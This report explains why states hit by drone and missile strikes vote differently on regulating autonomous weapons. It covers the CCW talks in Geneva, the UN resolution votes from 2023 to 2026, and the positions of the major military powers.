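# Why states hit by remote warfare take different positions on AI arms control

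## What remote warfare and autonomous weapons are, and where states negotiate about them

Remote warfare is the use of force from a distance, mainly with drones and missiles, so that the attacker's people face little danger. For more than a decade, the United States has used drones in Somalia to fire at members of al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. The crews steer the drones from bases far from the fighting, and Somalia has no weapon that could reach the United States.

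Autonomous weapons may widen that gap. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2014 diplomats in Geneva have been discussing whether to ban such weapons, restrict them or leave them to existing law. Support for a ban only partly follows the divide between states hit by drones and states that launch them. Pakistan, where American drones also struck for years, has joined a call for negotiations. Somalia has not even joined the convention under which the Geneva talks take place. Why do governments with similar experience of remote strikes take such different positions? Can states agree on rules when those that would have to give up the weapon are rarely its targets?

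### Who decides in a remote strike

Public debate tends to confuse remotely piloted drones, AI targeting support and autonomous weapons. A hypothetical strike can illustrate the differences. A missile destroys a pickup truck driving along a country road with four armed men in the back.

Suppose a remotely piloted drone fired the missile. People found the truck, judged it to be a target and attacked it. The drone's crew work at a ground station that may be thousands of kilometres away. They watch the truck on video, compare it with what intelligence officers have told them, ask a commander for permission and fire. If a bus pulls up alongside before the missile lands, the operator can sometimes steer the missile into empty ground.

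AI targeting support is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve. Overnight, a program might search phone records, drone video and past journeys, and rank the truck fourth on a list of vehicles likely to carry fighters. An officer reads the entry and approves it, and the same crew fires the same missile. Formally, a person still makes the decision. But while an officer with an hour to spare and the original video may catch a mistake in the list, one with forty entries to clear before noon will mostly approve what the program proposed.

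An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets within limits that a person sets. For example, a commander might launch a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target to dive into, and limit it to pickup trucks carrying armed men on one stretch of road for the next two hours. If the camera registers a truck and the software matches it to that profile, the drone attacks. The commander may hear about that particular truck afterwards or never. If the men in it were herders carrying rifles to protect their animals, no person would have been looking at them when the drone attacked.

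Governments define autonomous weapons in much the same way. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Geneva expert group, describes a "lethal autonomous weapons system" (LAWS in official documents) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A system must do all of this to qualify. A cruise missile that flies itself to fixed coordinates does not qualify, because a planner chose the coordinates. A targeting program whose list an officer approves does not qualify either, even if the approval is hasty.

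The rules that follow apply only to weapons that fit this description. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, called the description essential in its paper for the group's last session and asked states not to weaken it or reduce its scope (ICRC, 2026). It is hard to tell from outside whether a drone fits the description, because a drone that an operator steers by hand can hunt alone after a software update. Some drones fall between the two, because a pilot picks the target but the drone finishes the attack by itself if jamming cuts the radio link.

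Most remote strikes on states so far have come from remotely piloted drones and from missiles aimed at targets that people had chosen. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gives Ukraine as its example of a battlefield with autonomous weapons, but places American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza under "military AI more broadly". Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones, but not yet on a wide scale. The Geneva talks therefore concern a weapon that many people now living under drone attack have not yet encountered.

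### The convention in Geneva

Most of the negotiating takes place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It is a framework convention, with a main text that holds general provisions, such as how to join and add to it, and separate protocols that ban or limit particular weapons. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war, so campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite that ban. States adopted the most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, in 2003.

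Each state chooses which protocols to accept. In March 2025 the convention had 128 parties, but only 99 had accepted the 2003 protocol, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that joined it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan are all parties to the convention. Somalia, Yemen, Libya, Syria and Iran are not, and Sudan signed in 1981 but never ratified.

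The parties to the convention normally meet once a year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. The Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work on autonomous weapons, and its latest mandate gave it ten days of formal meetings a year. Its delegations consist largely of diplomats, with military and legal advisers. Any party may take part, and other states may attend. The group can draft text and make recommendations, but it cannot create law. It reports to the parties, who decide what happens next.

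At each of these levels the parties decide by consensus. A text passes if no party objects, so any one of the 128 can stop it, and any deal is likely to rest on what the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) calls "a low common denominator". The rule can also stall modest business. In 2021 the expert group could not agree on how to reflect its deliberations, according to Digital Watch's running summary of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) records that none of the regional groups could at first find a chair for the annual meeting. A Ugandan diplomat eventually took the job on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one, with no general debate.

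The need for consensus also affects the wording. In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument might be a treaty, a declaration or a list of good practices. Governments that oppose a treaty could therefore help write the text without conceding that it would ever bind them, while those that want one could treat it as a first draft.

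The best argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks, since nobody there can outvote them. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026 that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the best possible platform for the subject and that taking it to other forums would be counterproductive. A majority can still start negotiations under Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol. According to Stop Killer Robots, if 65 or more parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states.

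### The General Assembly in New York

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly handles disarmament. Each of the 193 UN members has one vote, so Somalia and Yemen each have as much voting power as the United States. A majority is enough to pass a resolution, which then goes to the full Assembly. These resolutions do not legally bind any state, even those that voted for them.

In the autumn of 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, by the count of Stop Killer Robots (2025). No objector could block it. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the text that the full Assembly adopted that December, warns that such weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and spread to non-state groups. It also calls on the parties to the CCW to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In Geneva, where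 those parties meet, a single state can block that step despite the large majority in New York.

The CCW parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and at the end of 2016 created the expert group, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The group's 2023 mandate ran until 2026, and it adopted its report, with the agreed set of elements, on 4 September 2026 (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In November the review conference extended the talks to 2028 without committing any state to binding rules.

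### What states are arguing over

A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of one. Other governments have preferred a political declaration, which states can break without breaking the law, or a compilation of existing rules and good practice. Some hold that no new law is needed because humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covers every weapon. That law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and take precautions. If the CCW cannot produce a binding instrument, willing states could write a treaty outside it.

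Few supporters of a treaty want to ban everything that fits the definition. Warships have long carried guns that can automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, and hardly any government proposes to give those up. This is the reason for the two-tier approach, in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for negotiations along these lines.

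The dispute is over what belongs in each tier. The ICRC (2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, and to limit the rest to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks. An autonomous version of the pickup truck strike would probably fail on both counts, because the target profile describes armed men and the pickup is a military target only because of who is riding in it. The proposal would not change the legality of the strike if it were remotely piloted or used AI targeting support.

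The phrase "meaningful human control" runs through both tiers. Campaigners introduced it to argue that having a person press the button is not enough, and that somebody must understand what the weapon will do, know the circumstances of the attack and have time to stop it. States have never agreed on a definition, and the expert group's drafts have instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "appropriate" leaves more discretion to the commander, and to the government that trained the commander. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on the talks, noted that one delegation wanted a ban on systems that satisfy neither formula. By September 2026 the wording had become enough of a grievance that two civil society groups held a side event in Geneva on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the programme on UNODA's meeting page.

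Governments with very different armed forces can all endorse "human control" because the phrase is vague. But without a definition, it can't settle the sort of question it was meant to settle, such as whether an officer who has to clear forty entries on a target list before noon controls any of the strikes or only formally approves them.

### Struck states, striking states and the Global South

A struck state is one where foreign forces, or forces using foreign-supplied weapons, have repeatedly carried out remote strikes. This includes countries like Sudan, where both sides of a civil war use foreign-supplied drones. A striking state is one that carries out remote strikes outside its own territory. A state can be both. Russia fires drones and missiles at Ukrainian cities, and Ukrainian drones hit refineries and airfields deep inside Russia. American drones struck Pakistan for years, and Pakistan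 has since attacked targets in Afghanistan with its own aircraft and drones.

The roles also do not divide neatly between rich and poor states. "Global South" is a loose name for the states of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific outside the rich industrial group, and no delegation in Geneva represents it. The formal groups in the CCW are the Non-Aligned Movement, which began in the Cold War among states that joined neither side, and two groups built around western and eastern Europe. States' positions on autonomous weapons do not follow these groups either. The joint call for negotiations that Pakistan supported in 2025 was submitted on behalf of 44 governments, including Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Palestine, France and Germany. India was not on the list, and Cuba and Venezuela each submitted their own paper. Stop Killer Robots observed that the supporters included both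 states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and countries that such weapons could harm most.

A government and the people living under the strikes can want different things. Somalia's government is fighting al-Shabaab, an armed group that wants to overthrow it, and has welcomed American help, including drones. A family living where the strikes happen may fear al-Shabaab and the drones equally, or may have lost a son to one of them, but the government decides how Somalia votes at the United Nations.

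## Which states are struck, which do the striking, and how each group votes

Nobody keeps a complete record of remote strikes. Governments that launch them announce some and keep others secret, and the governments of the states they hit often cannot reach the sites. Most public information comes from journalists, charities and UN monitors, who each count differently. Their figures show clearly enough which states launch strikes and which are hit, but they are much less useful for comparing wars.

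### How many strikes, and how many dead

The American drone campaign in Pakistan is one of the best documented, because two organisations counted its strikes and deaths separately. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, recorded 430 strikes from 2004 to 2018 and between 2,515 and 4,026 deaths. New America, a think tank in Washington, counted slightly fewer strikes and between 2,366 and 3,702 deaths. Their estimates of civilian deaths differ more, at 424 to 969 for the Bureau and 245 to 303 for New America.

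Both organisations worked mainly from press reports, so much of the gap between their civilian death counts comes from how they handled reports that conflicted or left the victims' status unclear. If one newspaper reported six dead militants and another reported four militants and two shopkeepers, the Bureau would record zero to two civilian deaths. New America counted people it could not classify separately, and in Pakistan it put between 211 and 328 deaths in that category. If all of them were civilians, New America's upper figure for civilian deaths would rise to 631, well inside the Bureau's range.

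In July 2016 the Obama administration released its own count of deaths from 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2009 and 2015. It estimated that the strikes had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants, while the Bureau's estimate for the same period was 380 to 801. Officials said they had intelligence that outsiders lacked, which must sometimes have been true. But the release did not break the figure down by country or by strike, so outsiders could not check it.

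By early 2020, the Bureau had recorded at least 336 American strikes and 1,020 deaths in Yemen, and at least 202 strikes and 1,197 deaths in Somalia. It then stopped counting and handed the work to Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm from air attacks. American strikes in Somalia have continued since then, so the Bureau's total there is a minimum. Airwars collects claims from local media and social networks and grades each one by the strength of the evidence. The Bureau's figure for Afghanistan, more than 13,000 strikes, is far larger, but it includes crewed aircraft as well as drones.

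Drones from Türkiye, China, the United Arab Emirates and Iran have enabled many more forces in Africa to carry out strikes. Drone Wars UK, a British research group, counted at least 943 civilians killed in about 50 drone attacks in six African countries, including Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan, between November 2021 and November 2024. The count covers only attacks that killed civilians, so it does not show how many strikes took place or how many fighters died. ACLED, an organisation that logs political violence around the world, records a wider range of attacks, but it puts air strikes and drone strikes in one category and prefers the lower figure when reports of deaths conflict. Its data can show that attacks from the air doubled in a province without showing whether the aircraft were crewed. In September 2025, a single drone strike killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher, in western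 Sudan, during morning prayers.

Gaza, Lebanon and Ukraine have higher death tolls than any of the drone campaigns, but those tolls cover much more than remote strikes. Gaza's health ministry, whose count passed 70,000 at the end of November 2025, includes deaths from bombs, shells and bullets and does not separate fighters from civilians. Lebanon's health ministry, which counted about 4,000 deaths between October 2023 and the ceasefire of November 2024, does not separate them either. UN monitors in Ukraine count only civilian deaths that they have individually checked. By the end of 2025 they had confirmed close to 15,000 since the full-scale invasion, and they believe the true number is considerably higher. The figures for Gaza and Ukraine and the Bureau's figure for Pakistan measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

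Even when both sides can strike, their losses may be very uneven. In June 2025 Israel and Iran attacked each other for twelve days, Israel mostly with aircraft and drones and Iran with missiles and drones. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths and Israel about 30. Iran came under attack again in 2026.

### Three groups of states

In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Thalif Deen (2026), a journalist at the United Nations, lists current wars in which drones have prompted calls for a treaty, namely those in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon and Iran and the civil wars in Africa. Deen calls the drones autonomous weapons, though people steer most of them. The three groups below add the older American campaigns and the states that launch strikes. They leave out Palestine because it is an observer at the United Nations and has no vote there.

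| Group | State | Remote strikes | Votes against and abstentions (General Assembly 2023–25; for 2026, only First Committee votes against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck | Iraq | American, Turkish and Iranian strikes | None |
| Struck | Lebanon | Israeli strikes | None |
| Struck | Libya | Foreign-supplied drones on both sides of the civil war | None |
| Struck | Mali | French drones until 2022; its own army's Turkish drones | Against in 2023 |
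| Struck | Niger | Its own army's Turkish drones | Abstained in 2023 |
| Struck | Somalia | American strikes; Turkish drones | None |
| Struck | Sudan | Foreign-supplied drones on both sides of the civil war | None |
| Struck | Syria | Israeli, American and Turkish strikes | Abstained in 2023 and 2024 |
| Struck | Yemen | American, Saudi and Israeli strikes | None |
| Striking | Türkiye | Strikes in Iraq and Syria | Abstained in 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
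| Striking | United Kingdom | Strikes in Iraq and Syria | None |
| Striking | United States | Strikes in Somalia, Yemen, Pakistan and elsewhere | Against in 2025 and 2026 |
| Both | Iran | Exchanges fire with Israel; American strikes on its territory | Abstained in 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| Both | Israel | Strikes Gaza, Lebanon, Syria, Iran and Yemen; Iran and armed groups fire at it | Abstained in 2023 and 2024; against in 2025 and 2026 |
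| Both | Pakistan | American drones until 2018; strikes in Afghanistan | None |
| Both | Russia | Exchanges strikes with Ukraine | Against in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Both | Ukraine | Exchanges strikes with Russia | Abstained in 2024 |

Some placements are open to dispute. Mali and Niger count as struck states because foreign-made drones have repeatedly hit targets in both countries, but their own armies now fly those drones, so their governments have more in common with a weapon's owner than with its target. Yemen's UN seat belongs to the government that the Houthis, an armed movement, drove out of the capital they now hold, so Houthi missile attacks on Israel do not make that government a striking one. The United States counts as a state that strikes but is not struck, because its own territory is out of reach. Its soldiers abroad can still be hit, as when a drone killed three at a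 base in Jordan in January 2024.

Saudi Arabia and India are harder to classify. Saudi Arabia bombed Yemen for years, largely with crewed aircraft, and Houthi drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants. India and Pakistan fired drones and missiles at each other for four days in May 2025, which may be too short to count as repeated strikes.

### Four resolutions and their votes

The General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons came in 2023, and the First Committee has passed a new one every autumn since, each more demanding than the last. The 2023 text asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and put the subject on the next year's agenda. In 2024 states agreed to two days of open consultations in New York. The 2025 text looked towards "future negotiations", and the 2026 text asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations".

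The committee's result and the full Assembly's differ more than one might expect.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting | Yes as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 93% |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 | 91% |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 91% |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 90% |
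| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 24 | 92% |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 93% |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 92% |

The number of yes votes depends heavily on which states are present. In 2023, support fell by twelve between the committee and the Assembly, while the total number of votes fell by ten. The Assembly voted on 22 December, when some diplomats may already have left for the holidays. The committee's 163 yes votes in October 2026 were seven more than it recorded in 2025. Comparing them with the Assembly vote of December 2025 would misleadingly suggest a loss of one.

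The share of yes votes has stayed between 90% and 93%, even as the demands have become stronger. With support that high, a yes vote reveals little about a government.

A yes vote did not always mean support for a treaty. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution, but Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the text contained no mandate for treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, had vigorously opposed one.

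Resolutions on military AI do not always win large majorities. In 2025 the Assembly also voted on a text demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the result as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining, which means 69% of the states that voted were in favour. France and the United Kingdom, which have nuclear weapons, both voted against. Neither had opposed or abstained on the autonomous weapons text. That text probably owes part of its support to how little it asks of the states that vote for it. Stop Killer Robots called both the 2024 and the 2025 versions "a modest approach".

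### Who voted against or abstained

Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Eleven states abstained: China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

In the UN General Assembly's 2024 vote, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and fifteen states abstained. Six of the fifteen (China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye) had also abstained in 2023. India switched from no to abstaining, and North Korea from abstaining to no. The other eight, also new abstainers, were Fiji, Nicaragua, Ukraine and five NATO members on the alliance's eastern flank (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania). Mali, Niger, Madagascar and the United Arab Emirates switched to yes.

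In 2025 Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Burundi and the United States had switched from yes to no within a year, and Argentina from yes to abstaining. The Baltic states, Fiji, India, Romania, Syria and Ukraine no longer opposed or abstained, but they may not all have voted yes, since sixteen members cast no vote.

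Five states voted against the resolution of October 2026: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names these five but gives only the number of abstentions, nine. Burundi, which had previously voted against, no longer did. These are committee votes, so some could change in the full Assembly. In 2023, Niger voted against the resolution in the First Committee, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, but abstained in the Assembly seven weeks later and voted yes the following year.

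Across the three Assembly votes, 26 of the 193 members opposed the resolution or abstained at least once. Eight did so every time: Belarus, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Fourteen did so only once, so the rest of the group changes considerably from year to year.

### How the three groups compare

In the 2024 roll call, eight of the nine states that are struck but do not strike others voted yes, and Syria abstained. Of the five states that are both struck and strike others, only Pakistan voted yes. Among the states that only strike, the United States and the United Kingdom voted yes, and Türkiye abstained.

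Across the three Assembly votes, nine struck states voted against or abstained in four of 27 cases (15%), compared with 46 of 579 (8%) for all UN members. This is the opposite of what one would expect if being struck pushed governments towards a treaty. But two of the four cases are Mali and Niger, whose own armies fly drones. Without those two states, the rate is two in 21, about 10%, and both cases are Syria. The other six states, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen, all voted yes in 2024 and neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2023 or 2025.

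The states that both strike and are struck stand out much more, having opposed the resolution or abstained in 10 of 15 votes. Including Saudi Arabia and India would make it 15 of 21. Ukraine and Pakistan are the exceptions. Ukraine abstained once, and Pakistan never opposed the resolution or abstained. The three states that only strike withheld their support in four of nine votes, and Türkiye accounted for three of the four.

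These numbers are very small and depend on which states are put in each group. They also reflect fewer independent decisions than they seem to, because Iran's three abstentions are probably one policy repeated. They are not enough to conclude that being struck has no effect, since most states vote yes whatever has happened to them, which leaves little room for any group to show unusual enthusiasm. Reluctance is easier to see in the votes, and it is more common among governments that have the weapons than among those that have only been struck by them. The exchange of fire does not explain all of this reluctance, because Russia, Israel and Iran have other reasons to resist outside rules on their forces.

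A vote against the resolution on autonomous weapons may not show a specific objection to it. On the same day in 2025, the Assembly voted on a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which only arranged further discussions. Ten states opposed it or abstained, and all ten also opposed or abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution. Two of them, Argentina and Burundi, had also voted against the text on AI and nuclear weapons, so their votes on autonomous weapons may reflect a general attitude to such resolutions at the time. China, Poland and Türkiye withheld support only from the text on autonomous weapons, and either backed the broader resolution or did not vote on it. Their abstentions are better evidence of a specific worry about losing the weapon.

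Absences also distort the picture. Afghanistan, where American aircraft and drones carried out thousands of strikes, did not vote in 2024. Diplomats of the government that the Taliban overthrew in 2021 still held its UN seat. Azerbaijan, which used Turkish and Israeli drones effectively against Armenian forces in 2020, did not vote either. A state's vote may also come from a government that soon falls. Syria abstained on 2 December 2024, six days before President Bashar al-Assad fled the country.

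### Costlier signals than a vote

Attending consultations or submitting views takes more effort than voting yes, and fewer states did either. In December 2024, 166 states voted for the resolution that set up two days of consultations in New York, and 96 states attended them the following May. Governments could also send their views to the Secretary-General for a report, and the 58 submissions he received came from just over 73 countries.

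Co-sponsoring a resolution takes slightly more commitment than voting for it, because a government puts its name to the text before knowing how the vote will go. Austria's 2023 resolution had 42 co-sponsors. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) lists 27 sponsors for the second resolution, including Austria. The group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists 31 for the 2025 resolution.

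None of the seventeen states in the three groups is on either list. Of the 31 sponsors in 2025, twelve came from Latin America and the Caribbean and eight from Europe, the latter mostly small countries such as Malta and San Marino. Only two, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, were African, although the use of armed drones has spread quickly in Africa. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments had already called for a binding instrument in a joint statement in February 2023, and fifteen Caribbean states adopted their own declaration that September.

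Two sponsors, Palestine and Armenia, have direct experience of drone warfare, and both faced weapons they could not match. Palestine supported the text in both years. In 2025 it was not among the 21 sponsors of the UN General Assembly's original draft of 14 October, but it added its name before the committee voted on 6 November. Armenia, whose forces suffered heavily from Azerbaijan's drones in 2020, became a sponsor in 2025. Somalia, Yemen, Lebanon and Sudan did not sponsor the text, although their experience is at least as severe.

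Those four states may be missing from the list of sponsors for practical reasons. A sponsor needs a diplomat who follows the subject, has time to read drafts, and can get an answer from the capital within days. A government at war may have nobody to spare for a resolution about a future weapon. Austria and its allies also ask their usual partners first, so the list partly reflects existing working relationships. The absence of these states therefore shows that struck states have not led the campaign in New York, but it is weak evidence of whether they want a treaty.

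Support expressed in Geneva is more specific, because states have to declare themselves ready to negotiate on a particular draft. Brazil made that declaration on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, puts the number above 70 a year later. Pakistan backed the joint call in 2025 although it had not sponsored that year's resolution in New York, which suggests that a government can care about the subject and still be missing from one of the lists. The Geneva appeal addressed only parties to the convention. Five of the nine struck states are not parties, so the growth in support there is not evidence of what those five governments want.

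## What the major military powers say, and their reasons

Few governments openly reject a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, counts only about a dozen opponents of a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). China says it supports one, but on conditions that could delay it for years. Britain, Japan and South Korea vote for the resolutions in New York and ask for talks with no predetermined outcome.

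### The United States

The United States would accept guidelines but no new law. Before the review conference of November 2026, it proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair of the talks had proposed negotiating a binding protocol within two years.

American diplomats have given the same main reason since the expert group first met. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a US working paper for that meeting, described the law of war as a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. In 2024 the United States told the UN Secretary-General that the law of war already supplies the prohibitions and regulations, and that states should spell out how each rule applies to autonomous weapons.

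The United States and nine allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, wrote a set of draft articles, which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The draft looks like a treaty, but its prohibitions rest on existing law. For instance, a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians would change nothing, because deliberately attacking civilians is already a war crime whatever the weapon.

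The United States has changed its votes more than its policy. In March 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty, but in 2024 the United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution. It voted against the 2025 resolution. By then the text looked towards "future negotiations", and Donald Trump had returned to the presidency.

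The change of president probably explains more than the change of wording. That same autumn, the United States also switched its vote from yes to no on the milder resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology, and connects the objection with Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI.

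### Russia

At the November 2026 conference, Russia's delegation objected even to treaty language, refusing the word "negotiate" and reportedly also "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia had announced no position beforehand, but its diplomats had explained their votes in New York at length.

The fullest explanation came in November 2025 and appears in the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). The Russian delegate said that international law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and needs no modernising. He opposed "artificial bans", dismissed ethical requirements as subjective, and objected to giving campaigners, academics and companies an equal place beside governments. He also argued that autonomous weapons can perform better than human-operated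 ones and make fewer errors.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) gives nearly the same reasons for the previous year's vote, when Russia opposed the resolution as a whole and also ten of its individual paragraphs. Russia was already resisting a treaty in Geneva before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the war did not create its position, though it may have hardened it.

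Russian diplomats present part of their position as resistance to Western influence. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), they called "responsible use", the idea behind the resolution on military AI, an "exclusively Western approach" and said humanitarian law does not contain its criteria. That complaint could appeal to governments in the Global South that have no stake in Russian weapons.

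### China

China supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). Until then, the delegation said, states should agree on the definition of an autonomous weapon and the scope of the rules. China has abstained on each of the Assembly's resolutions.

How much this support matters depends on how China defines the weapons. In a 2018 working paper, Chinese diplomats listed five basic characteristics and presented them as common to all lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition. In 2022 China applied the same list to a category of "unacceptable" weapons that it said states should ban. It described weapons that stay under human control, so that a person can suspend them at any time, as "acceptable".

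The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that China bought in the 1990s, illustrates the effect. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles for hours, scanning for radar signals. When it detects one that matches its library, it dives at the transmitter and explodes. It identifies, selects and engages that particular target without anyone approving it, so it fits the expert group's description of an autonomous weapon.

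| Characteristic on China's list | The Harpy | A weapon China would ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | Partly: people choose the area and the type of target | Yes |
| Impossible to stop once started | Depends on the version; with its successor, the Harop, an operator can call off the attack | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets | No: it attacks only radars | Yes |
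| Learns during use and exceeds what people expected of it | No | Yes |

The Harpy would meet the Chinese definition only if it attacked anything it met, could not be called back and taught itself to attack new kinds of target. No commander would want such a weapon, because it would be as dangerous to the army that launched it as to the enemy. The definition would also exclude the loitering munition that hunts pickup trucks along one road for two hours, because it has a fixed target profile and a time limit.

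One argument for a ban this narrow is that every major power could probably accept it. But it would remove nothing from any existing arsenal, including China's. When China first endorsed a ban, in April 2018, it also limited the ban to use, not development.

China may since have weakened its position on the definition. In September 2026 it let the GGE on LAWS adopt the group's set of elements, although the group's description of an autonomous weapon is much wider than China's. But the group had offered that description only for its own work, on the condition that nothing was settled until everything was. Chinese negotiators could accept the wide description as the scope of the talks and bring back their five characteristics when states decide what to ban.

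### India and Israel

India voted against the first resolution but did not oppose the 2025 one. No other major power that began as an opponent has moved as far. Indian diplomats have long said that a treaty would be premature and that any talks belong in the CCW. India probably dropped its opposition because the 2025 text, unlike the previous one, left the work to the parties in Geneva. That let India change its vote without moving any closer to a treaty.

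In 2025 India told the United Nations committee that it wanted a treaty on weapons in space that was "universally acceptable, verifiable and multilaterally negotiated". If India applied the same standard to autonomous weapons, China and Pakistan would have to join, and someone would need a way to check the software in their drones.

The Straits Times reports that Israel, like the United States and Russia, argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Israel switched from abstaining to voting against the resolution in 2025, the same year as the United States, which suggests alignment with Washington. But the resolution also became more demanding that year, and the votes alone cannot show which influenced Israel more.

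### Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Japan

Britain votes for the resolutions but will not commit to a treaty in advance. In November 2025 its delegate, speaking for fifteen governments including Japan, South Korea, Canada and Poland, said that any negotiations must take place in the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome". A year later 50 states, led by Ireland, asked for a strict negotiating mandate, and Britain did not join them. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, adds that Britain has previously considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

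France and Germany signed the Irish statement. Some years earlier, they had proposed only a non-binding political declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. France now wants a mandate to ban completely autonomous weapons and regulate those with autonomous functions.

France and Germany's position in the final days is less clear. They had signed a call for a strict mandate in October, but in November, on the eve of the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that they and Britain were proposing an instrument whose legal force would be left undecided. Perhaps France and Germany preferred a treaty and offered looser wording to keep the United States in the negotiations.

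France's ban may also be narrower than it sounds. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee reserved the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that could change their own rules for attacking, beyond the limits commanders had set. The Harpy would fall outside that ban, as it does China's. But unlike China, France also wants binding rules for weapons the ban doesn't cover, and those rules would apply to the Harpy.

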